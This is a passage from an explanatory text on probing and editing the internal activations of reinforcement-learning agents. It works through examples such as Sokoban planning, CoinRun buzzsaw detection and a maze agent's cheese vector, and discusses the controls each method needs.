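To probe for "a ladder is behind the wall", the evaluator runs the trained agent through many worlds and records the activations of its memory layer at every step. The simulator's records supply the true label for each step. The evaluator then fits the probe on some of the worlds and scores it on the others, without changing the agent's weights. The evaluator needs to hold out whole worlds rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps in one episode are nearly identical and a probe could memorise them.

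The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation x by a weight w and adds up the results:

P(ladder behind wall) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the model by Burden and colleagues. Fitting adjusts the weights and the constant b to make the true labels as probable as possible. With only two activations, 2 and 0.5, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b = −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 82%.

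Raw accuracy is a poor score when the property is rare. Suppose a ladder is behind the wall in 100 of 1,000 recorded steps. A probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of step:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct "yes" answers / all true "yes" steps + correct "no" answers / all true "no" steps)

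The probe that always outputs "no" has a balanced accuracy of ½(0/100 + 900/900) = 50%, the same as guessing. A probe that is right on 80 of the 100 ladder steps and 810 of the 900 other steps has a balanced accuracy of 85%, even though its raw accuracy is slightly lower (89% rather than 90%).

### What to compare the score with

Even a high balanced accuracy is weak evidence without controls. In the following invented results, the wall slides in front of the ladder around step 50 in most worlds.

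| What the probe used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained agent's memory | 86% |
| Memory of the same network before training | 66% |
| Current image only | 58% |
| Trained agent's memory, with random labels | 55% |
| Trained agent's memory, tested where the wall moves at varying times | 61% |

The last row suggests that the probe was mostly detecting how much time had passed, even though the first four rows look like good evidence that the agent has learned to keep track of the ladder.

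Probe results need to be compared with those from an untrained network because random weights can preserve a lot of information. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled a point's two coordinates into 256 numbers and fed them to untrained networks. A linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from networks with about 100 units. If a probe does as well on an untrained agent as on a trained one, its success doesn't show that the agent learned the information through training.

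The raw input matters for a similar reason. If the current image shows the ladder's feet under the wall, a probe could find the ladder without any help from the agent's memory. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, which is the best prediction from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from everything the network received:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

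Suppose the step number alone predicts the hidden ladder with 84% balanced accuracy, and the full history of images allows 95%. The probe's 86% then recovers only 2 of the 11 percentage points, or 18%, that the images could add to the step number. The floor (here 84%) and the ceiling (95%) also need recalculating for new worlds. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, because the new data contained less information.

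Random labels test whether the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language network for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label that a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the network. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the random-label score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-label score. This control isn't perfect, because random-label scores depend on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that they dropped substantially when the probed network was untrained.

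To control for easier cues such as elapsed time, the evaluator can shuffle the labels among steps with the same step number. Elapsed time then predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for positions in a text, and all 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled versions.

A stronger test is to build worlds where the cue no longer predicts the property. A low score there shows that this probe relied on the cue, but the network may still contain the information. The evaluator should fit a new probe in the altered worlds before concluding that the agent no longer tracks the ladder.

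### What XLand's agents kept track of

DeepMind researchers examined the activations of their final XLand agent over 30,000 episodes of the test tasks. They sorted the activations into clusters, rather than fitting probes to labels, and then checked whether the cluster alone was enough to tell if a property was true. They counted a property as represented if the clusters predicted it with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8.

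| Property | Found in the agent's memory or the part that combined memory with the goal? |
|---|---|
| It is early in the episode | Yes |
| The agent is holding an object | Yes |
| The agent is in a rewarded state | Yes |
| All relations in the goal, including those for options the agent isn't pursuing | No |

The result for holding an object is less impressive than it looks, because the agent receives that information as an input. The result for the rewarded state is more interesting, because the agent never receives its reward as an input. But the network was also trained directly on the relations in its goals, so the result doesn't show that reward alone would produce this knowledge.

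*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* suggests that the relations are missing because the agent attends mainly to the option it is following. This is plausible, but clusters reflect the largest differences between activations, and a probe trained on labels might still find the missing relations in smaller differences.

These properties also provide little evidence about tools. After the agent made its ramp to the purple pyramid, the researchers recognised an activity pattern they associate with a "content" agent. This pattern could mean that the agent expects reward soon, whether or not it has recognised a ramp.

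### Asking an agent's memory questions

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, note that an agent may climb ladders and avoid snakes without representing that the ladders are brown or that five snakes are nearby. To look for such facts in the agent's memory, they trained a decoder, a network that starts from that memory, reads a question in English and gives a one-word answer. Training the decoder did not affect the agent.

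The agents explored a room with up to 20 objects, drawn from 50 types in 10 colours, and earned a reward for each object they visited. One kind of agent learned from reward alone. Two others also learned to predict what they would see next. CPC|A did this by telling real future images from false ones, and SimCore by generating future images. The decoder had to answer at the end of the episode, when the relevant object could be out of view. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

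| | All questions | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Colour of the object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, images blanked out | 29 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Reward alone | 31 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| CPC\|A | 32 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| SimCore | 60 | 72 | 81 | 59 |
| Agent trained to answer the questions | 63 | 96 | 81 | 72 |

Comparing SimCore's scores with a question-only baseline prevents a serious misreading. On questions about whether two groups of objects were equal in number, SimCore scored 73%, but the baseline scored 70% from the question alone.

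The agent trained on reward alone visited every object more than once, yet the decoder could extract almost nothing about what the objects were. A more powerful decoder didn't help. It did help with SimCore's memory, up to a point, so absolute scores depend partly on the decoder, but the difference between the agents doesn't seem to.

The experiment shows that an agent can succeed at a task even when knowledge of the objects can't be read from its activations. It doesn't rule out that reward can teach an agent about objects. The reward was the same for a red chair and a blue teddy, so the agent had no reason to remember which was which. An agent rewarded only for reaching ladders would at least have to distinguish ladders from other things.

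Das and colleagues also left certain combinations, such as a blue table, out of the decoder's training, while including other blue objects and tables of other colours. The decoder still did well above chance on the missing combinations when reading SimCore's memory. This suggests that the memory stores colour and shape so that they can be read separately, though the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

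### Readable but unused

A network can contain information that has no effect on what it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes read properties of sentences about equally well whether or not the network's task required them.

In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) probed seven robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Using the activations for the objects' names, the probes identified the heavier of two unfamiliar objects about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Xu then made containers heavier in simulation and signalled the change. For example, Xu increased a milk carton's weight from 32 to 309 grams and described it as full in the instruction.

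Three of the six policies tested lifted the heavy and light objects the same way. A fourth lifted more slowly after the instruction changed, even when the new wording described the container as empty. The other two lifted faster when they could see the contents, whereas people lift heavier things more slowly.

The policies evidently didn't adjust to the added weight. They may have encoded the change without using it, or they may not have encoded it. The probes had decoded the typical weight of a kind of object, not whether a particular carton was full. Probing for "this carton is full" during the lifting test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

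*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small project modelled on a study of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, used reward to train two agents to walk to different goals without seeing each other's instructions. A probe of one agent's memory predicted the partner's goal no better than chance at the start but scored 0.90 out of 1 by the fifth step. Writing a different goal into the memory hardly changed the agent's later behaviour. By the fifth step, the partner's goal might also have been predictable from its position on the board, so a probe of the raw input would be a useful comparison.

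### When the probe or the label is wrong

A strong probe can compute a property that the network never represents. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who compares neural networks to climate models, which may have no variable for a jet stream. Someone who knows what jet streams are could still train a classifier to find them in a climate model's numbers, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

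The clearest case is a network trained on the board game Othello, where players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The network learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves and was never given the board position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, could read the position from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. The network therefore seemed to store the position in a complicated form.

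*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the problem was labelling discs as black or white, because the network tracked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 37% |
| Commonest answer for that square and turn | 62% |
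| Linear, labels "black", "white" and "empty" | 75% |
| Non-linear, the same labels | 98.7% |
| Linear, labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum can express that rule, even when the activations contain both whether the disc is "mine" and whose turn it is, but a small neural network can. The non-linear probe could therefore convert the network's categories into human ones, which made it look as if the network itself used the human categories.

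A similar mismatch could easily occur with ladders if an agent has learned "way up" as a single category and treats ladders, ramps and ropes alike. A probe for "ladder" might do well in worlds with only ladders, then wrongly detect ladders at ramps. The evaluator can check which objects cause the errors and fit rival probes for "ladder", "climbable thing" and "brown thing" in worlds where these differ. Probes for hidden objects also need to be compared with rival probes. For example, "the ladder is here now" and "the ladder was last seen here" are always both true or both false if ladders never move, but they differ if the ladder was sliding when it went behind the wall.

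The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI is less likely to develop strange concepts of everyday objects than of physics or mathematics, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs or tables than by the features people use. But the argument depends on the system already picking out the human category reliably, and an agent trained by reward may not need that category. As Gibson pointed out, people can see what they can do with an object without classifying it.

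A poor score from a linear probe is therefore ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to reconstruct the map of a grid world from a language model's activations. Linear probes got only 39.1% of the map right, and non-linear probes did better, so the study suggests that the model encodes the map non-linearly. That explanation may be right, but the Othello result is a reason to try other labels first, such as positions relative to the agent.

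### When a readable map counts as a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn several of these controls into a definition. Let w be the state of the world, x the input it produces and z the network's activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that, at least approximately,

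g(z) = φ(w)

Here φ describes some aspect of the world, such as the positions of all ladders, and g is a probe that recovers the same description from the activations. A successful probe is nearly enough to meet this condition, so Li and colleagues add others.

| Condition | Meaning | Ladder example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the description from the input | A linear probe finds the ladders in the agent's memory but not in its images |
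| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers it from the output | The designers didn't train the network to report where ladders are |
| Causal | The description helps determine some aspect of the output | Changing the stored position changes where the agent walks |

The XLand agent's information about holding an object fails the first condition, because it is already in the input. Its information about rewarded states probably fails the second, if we count the network's predictions about each relation as part of its output. Either failure makes finding the information unsurprising, but the information may still be useful to the agent.

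The definition also differs from the one behind the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which concerned what an agent's choices reveal. Li and colleagues require evidence from inside the network, and they say that a program that plays noughts and crosses from a lookup table has no model of the game, however well it predicts. But they don't require any knowledge of what actions do. An agent could satisfy their definition with an accurate map of every ladder without representing that climbing one leads upwards. To test for affordances, an evaluator would also need to probe for the outcomes of actions, such as whether "up" would work from the agent's current position.

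### Importance maps

Importance maps, also called saliency maps, are a more popular way to examine agents that play from images. A program blurs or masks part of the image, or calculates the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, and colours the areas that most affect the network's output. If the map highlights a ladder, that part of the image affects the output, but the agent may not know what ladders are for.

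*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, but only three came with further experiments to test the explanation.

They then tested some explanations of their own. In Breakout, players can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. One agent's map highlighted such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the score harmed the agent's play by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly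 indicated that the score mattered but didn't show how the agent used it. The Pong maps that highlighted both paddles had the same problem.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that importance maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. They recommend stating which object is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should follow, then changing the game itself to see whether that behaviour occurs.

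The Breakout test is also limited because it mainly measured how the map changed. The agent might still aim at a moved tunnel even if the map no longer highlights it. Recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel moves would more directly test the claim about aiming.

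## Editing a network to see whether it uses a concept

An evaluator can test whether an agent uses the information a probe reads by changing the agent's activations and watching how it behaves. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in the ladder agent's activations that means "the ladder is in column 2". The evaluator leaves the real ladder in column 4 and writes this pattern into the network at every step. If the agent uses the pattern to find ladders, it should walk to column 2 and press "up", even though there is no ladder there. Otherwise, it should go to column 4 as usual.

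The prediction has to be this specific because almost any large change to a network affects behaviour. If the agent walks in circles after the edit, the evaluator learns only that the edit broke something.

### An agent that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward over 250 million steps. The agent is a recurrent network of a design called DRC. It has three layers and runs three times before every action, and each run is called a tick. DRC has no built-in simulator of the game or procedure for searching through moves. But earlier work had found that DRC agents play better when they have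 extra time before moving, which suggested that they learn to plan.

Each layer's memory is also an 8-by-8 grid, with 32 numbers for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores two facts about every square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label is "never" if the agent won't do that. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

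They then trained linear probes to predict a square's labels from its 32 numbers. Most squares are labelled "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. A label's F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages these scores across labels. These memory probes scored far higher than probes of the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares improved the raw-board probes a lot but the memory probes hardly at all, which suggests that the agent had already gathered what it needed about each square in one place.

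The raw board is an easy baseline to beat because one square and its neighbours reveal little about what will happen on that square later. The argument that the agent plans depends more on how the labels change over time and what happens when someone edits them.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

When the researchers drew the decoded pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once.

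Some plans also improved. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later plan sent one of the boxes elsewhere.

The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, but broader measurements support them. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the ticks passed. They also tested copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans were easier to decode tended to gain more from extra time.

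### Redirecting the agent

To edit a plan, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights for each label, which amounts to a direction in the agent's memory. Adding that list to a square's 32 numbers makes the label more likely to be decoded there:

new memory of the square = old memory + probe weights for the chosen label

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors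 of similar size. The table gives the success rates.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely from one set to another. They may have done well because each level offered only two routes, so a random edit that garbled the agent's information about the short route could have left the long one as the obvious alternative. The strongest result is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

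In the examples of edited plans, the researchers wrote in only the first step of the long route, but the decoded plan continued along the rest of it. The network had filled in the remaining steps, which is hard to explain if the edit merely forced a single move.

### A planned push is not quite an affordance

"This box will be pushed left" is a prediction about what the agent will do. The corresponding affordance is that the agent could push the box left, whether or not it ever does. The label "never" covers both squares where a push is impossible and squares where it is possible but pointless, so a probe for the label can't distinguish the two.

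The agent probably uses some information about affordances, because it abandons routes that require impossible pushes. To test for this directly, an evaluator could probe the network for whether a push to the left would work at a given square, using levels where the agent has no reason to push left. Editing the network's activations to represent a free square as blocked should then make the agent plan a detour.

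### Looking inside the planner

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied another trained network of the same design and found they could read its plans without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these "path channels" had carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

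They also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often the agent took a different action that they had chosen.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, pooled across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe direction for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
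| Probe direction for agent movements | 20.7% |

The highest score is the least interesting because those channels feed the part of the network that chooses the action, so editing them is close to choosing the action by hand. The lower scores for agent movements are partly due to the test, since those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Even so, the channels did better than the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but didn't affect it.

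The connections between channels resemble affordances more than the plans do. Some extend a route by one square in the direction of the move, so they encode where a push would take a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained with different seeds.

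AI systems have also repeated part of this research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the findings or web access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. They did better at probing than at editing, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. The result is encouraging, but the replication is not fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the language models may have seen the original paper in training.

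### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

An evaluator can also edit the weights, which changes the network permanently. In 2020, researchers did this with an agent trained on CoinRun, the platform game from the moved-coin experiment. They first identified patterns in a middle layer that responded to particular objects and affected the agent's value estimate. They then changed the weights by hand to blind one copy of the agent to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. They tested each copy on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

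| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Recording the cause of death makes this a much better test than recording only the overall failure rate. The agent blinded to buzzsaws died on them about 34 times as often but avoided enemies as well as before, so the edit hadn't just made it play worse in general. The other edit was less precise, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose. Some of these deaths may have happened because enemies can turn round.

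The last row shows that making buzzsaws invisible raised deaths from them by 31.8 percentage points. The edit raised them by 12.4 points, about 39% as much, so the agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. The researchers repeated the edit but couldn't get beyond about 50% of the effect of invisibility without harming the agent's other abilities.

### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese only in the top right corner. In this agent's training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in that corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

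About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that seemed to track the cheese. To check this, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely action at a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests they carried some other information too.

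The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability the agent gave to each step of the direct path to a chosen square. For small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they put real cheese on the square, so the agent had other ways of tracking cheese, just as the CoinRun agent had other ways of tracking buzzsaws.

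The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. A simple control for how strongly the agent pursued a target should have worked in both directions.

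Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. The edit may therefore have changed where the agent detected cheese rather than how strongly it was drawn to cheese, although Mini and colleagues describe what they found as representations of goals. One could test this by training an agent to seek or avoid cheese depending on an instruction, then editing the channels to represent a false cheese position. If the channels encode position, the agent should approach the false position under one instruction and avoid it under the other.

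### Agents with built-in concepts

Some agents, such as SCoBots, are easier to edit because their designers make them base every decision on a small set of concepts. But these concepts don't always have clear meanings.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7-by-7 board and grouped each agent's activations into 64 clusters. A new policy then chose moves based only on the current position's cluster. For each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the cluster with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases.

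This result is less impressive than it sounds because the cluster number was the policy's only input, so changing it was the only way to change the policy's choice. The 69.4% mostly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The clusters also have no labels, so nobody could predict which move an edit should produce. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with other random seeds, the clusters changed considerably.

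Pravetz also replaced the moves for one cluster at a time with random legal ones. The win rate fell from 100% to 51.8% for a cluster covering 15.4% of positions, but only to 90.6% for the most common cluster, which covered 33.0%. This shows that good moves matter more in some positions than in others, but it doesn't show what the clusters represent. Win rates are also a doubtful measure here, because another agent won 98% of its games with a policy that couldn't respond to the board. Its network put every position it met in play into the same cluster.

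*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent has 16 concept slots that can be more or less active. Training doesn't assign meanings to the slots, so the researchers labelled 11 of them afterwards by finding which part of the agent's observation each slot most affected when the network reconstructed the observation. They then held one slot fully off or fully on in a battle of three units against five, which the unedited team won every time.

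| Slot's label | Win rate with slot off | Win rate with slot on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Each figure comes from only ten battles. The 95% Wilson interval for zero wins in ten battles is 0% to 28%, so the worst results show a real drop, but a win rate of 0.90 is statistically indistinguishable from the unedited team's 1.00.

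The slots evidently affect play, but the results don't confirm the labels. The team loses every battle when the slot for enemy 3 is switched off, but only three in ten when the slot for enemy 5 is. That difference is odd if the first slot only tracks enemy 3. The slot may do more than its label suggests, or holding it off may disrupt the network generally. Sun and colleagues could find out by recording what goes wrong, as the CoinRun researchers did. If the team has only lost track of enemy 3, it should still fight the other four enemies properly.

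Correcting a concept is often a better test than disabling one, because random damage rarely makes an agent play better. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately undertrained agents' concept detectors, then corrected the detectors' mistakes during play. The benefit depended on the choice of concepts. In grid-world puzzles, agents using concepts chosen by the researchers' method earned 87% more reward after correction than those using any alternative set, but in the Atari game Boxing the advantage was only 0.5%. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, recommends trying both correct and deliberately wrong concepts. If neither makes much difference, the network is probably getting its information without using the concepts.

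### Controls for an edit

Suppose again that the ladder is in column 4, and the evaluator edits the network to represent it in column 2. The table lists four useful controls.

| Control | In the ladder world | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Run the same layouts with the network untouched | The agent would have gone to column 2 anyway |
| Random edit | Add a random vector of the same size | Any disturbance that large has this effect |
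| Wrong-target edit | Write in "the ladder is in column 5" | The edit sends the agent to column 2 whatever its content |
| Unrelated skills | Check that the agent still avoids walls and collects coins downstairs | The edit damaged the agent generally |

The wrong-target edit is the most demanding control because it differs from the real edit only in its content. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used it along with no-edit and random controls on a network that predicts the movements of two colliding objects. After a single edit to an object's velocity, the network predicted the appropriate new motion for 12 steps, and the edit passed the controls. Edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity, so without these controls the researchers might have overestimated what they could edit.

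### When a successful edit misleads

An edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. In a simplified example, a network has two activations. The first is 1 when the ladder is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, but nothing else in the network depends on it. The second can make the agent turn left, but it is always 0 in normal operation. The network's state is (1, 0) with the ladder on the left and (0, 0) with the ladder on the right.

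Now the evaluator puts the ladder on the right and copies in part of the difference between this run's activations and those from a run with the ladder on the left. The copied part is the one that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), so the state changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The second activation is no longer 0, so the agent turns left, and it looks as if the agent uses the diagonal direction to locate the ladder. Copying both activations in full would have given (1, 0), and the agent wouldn't have turned.

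Comparing the effect of a partial edit with that of copying the whole state is a useful check for illusory results. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that in the original study of a language model, an illusory direction reduced the measured preference between two answers by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer changed it by 8%. But a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than copying the whole state, so such a discrepancy suggests an illusion but does not prove one.

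To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026; not the pair cited above) planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt. They then trained edits to change which pronoun a model chose. In 81% to 100% of successful edits, most of the effect came through the planted pathways, except with a type of pathway designed to be hard to detect. Checking whether the edited activations looked normal didn't reveal the problem. In unmodified models from two families, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of a hidden pathway, but in a third family the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on one task. The test for these signs can miss pathways whose activity stays within its usual range, so these figures may be too low.

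This problem is less likely to affect the Sokoban edits, because Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the agent's behaviour rather than change it. If the edits had worked through a hidden pathway, that pathway would also have had to produce a complete, workable route by accident. The risk is greater when researchers tune an edit until it works, as Mini and colleagues did when they chose how far to raise the activation in the cheese channel.

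An edit that doesn't change the agent's behavior can also mislead. If the CoinRun edit had blinded the agent to only one weak cue for buzzsaws, the agent might still have avoided them using other cues, and the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the cue had no role. Before deciding that an agent doesn't use a concept, an evaluator should try removing all the known signals for it together, then compare the result with removing the object itself.

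## Which kinds of training produce object knowledge that transfers

Editing a network can show that an agent uses a concept, but not which part of its training produced it. To find out, researchers have to train agents in ways that differ in one respect and give them all the same test. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, did this with agents that follow short written instructions.

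### Lifting an object for the first time

The agent moved around a simulated 3D room, seeing it from its own viewpoint, and received instructions such as "find a helicopter" or "lift a pencil". The room contained two objects, and the agent earned a reward only for finding or lifting the right one. It trained on finding 43 kinds of object but on lifting only 31 of them. When the researchers told it to lift the other 12, which included a bus and a vase, it did so almost perfectly with no further training.

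An agent then learned to lift a set of small objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. Putting takes longer than lifting because the agent has to carry the object over the bed without hitting the headboard and then let go. The agent still succeeded at putting more than 90% of the time with ten objects it had only lifted in training.

These agents extended an action to new objects, but that may not have required much knowledge of them. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting works in nearly the same way for everything in the room, whatever its shape. The agent never had to learn what makes an object liftable. It could pass by going to whatever the instruction named and making the usual lifting movement. A closer test of affordances would include objects that look heavy and can't be moved, then check whether the agent leaves new heavy objects alone when it has a choice.

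### How many objects, and seen from where

The same study tested the effect of variety in the training objects, using instructions such as "find something that is not a box". Agents trained with 6, 40 or 100 kinds of object, and the researchers then tested them on eight new kinds. The agents chose correctly 40%, 60% and 78% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained with only six kinds usually went to the object they were supposed to avoid. The researchers suspect these agents had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects.

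Variety may have mattered for putting too. In a simpler version of that task, with only three objects to practise putting instead of about twenty, the success rate on new objects was 63%, compared with over 90%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Hill and colleagues used the simpler version to compare points of view, training five agents in each setting.

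| Setting | Success with new objects |
|---|---|
| Grid world, whole room seen from above | 40% |
| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 63% |

Most of the advantage of the 3D room therefore seems to come from centring the view on the agent. In a centred view, a bed two squares to the agent's left appears in the same part of the image wherever the agent stands. The centred view also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember more. The researchers ruled this out by testing a larger centred view that always showed the whole room, and the result was 64%. Results varied a lot between agents, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

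Moving around may also help. The researchers trained a network to identify from a single image whether, for example, the red ball was on the left or the right. It was correct for 80% of new combinations of colour and shape. An agent with nearly the same network, which walked up to the object instead, was correct every time. The researchers suggest that seeing each object from many angles teaches the agent more about it. But the agent could also take a closer look before choosing, so its test may have been easier. Training the single-image network on pictures from the agent's walks would help to separate these explanations.

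The instructions were probably not the main cause. In another grid task, agents had to collect all the objects of one type. Some were told the type, while others had to find it by trial. Both groups handled new combinations of colour and shape far better than chance.

### Goals, object lists and built-in affordances

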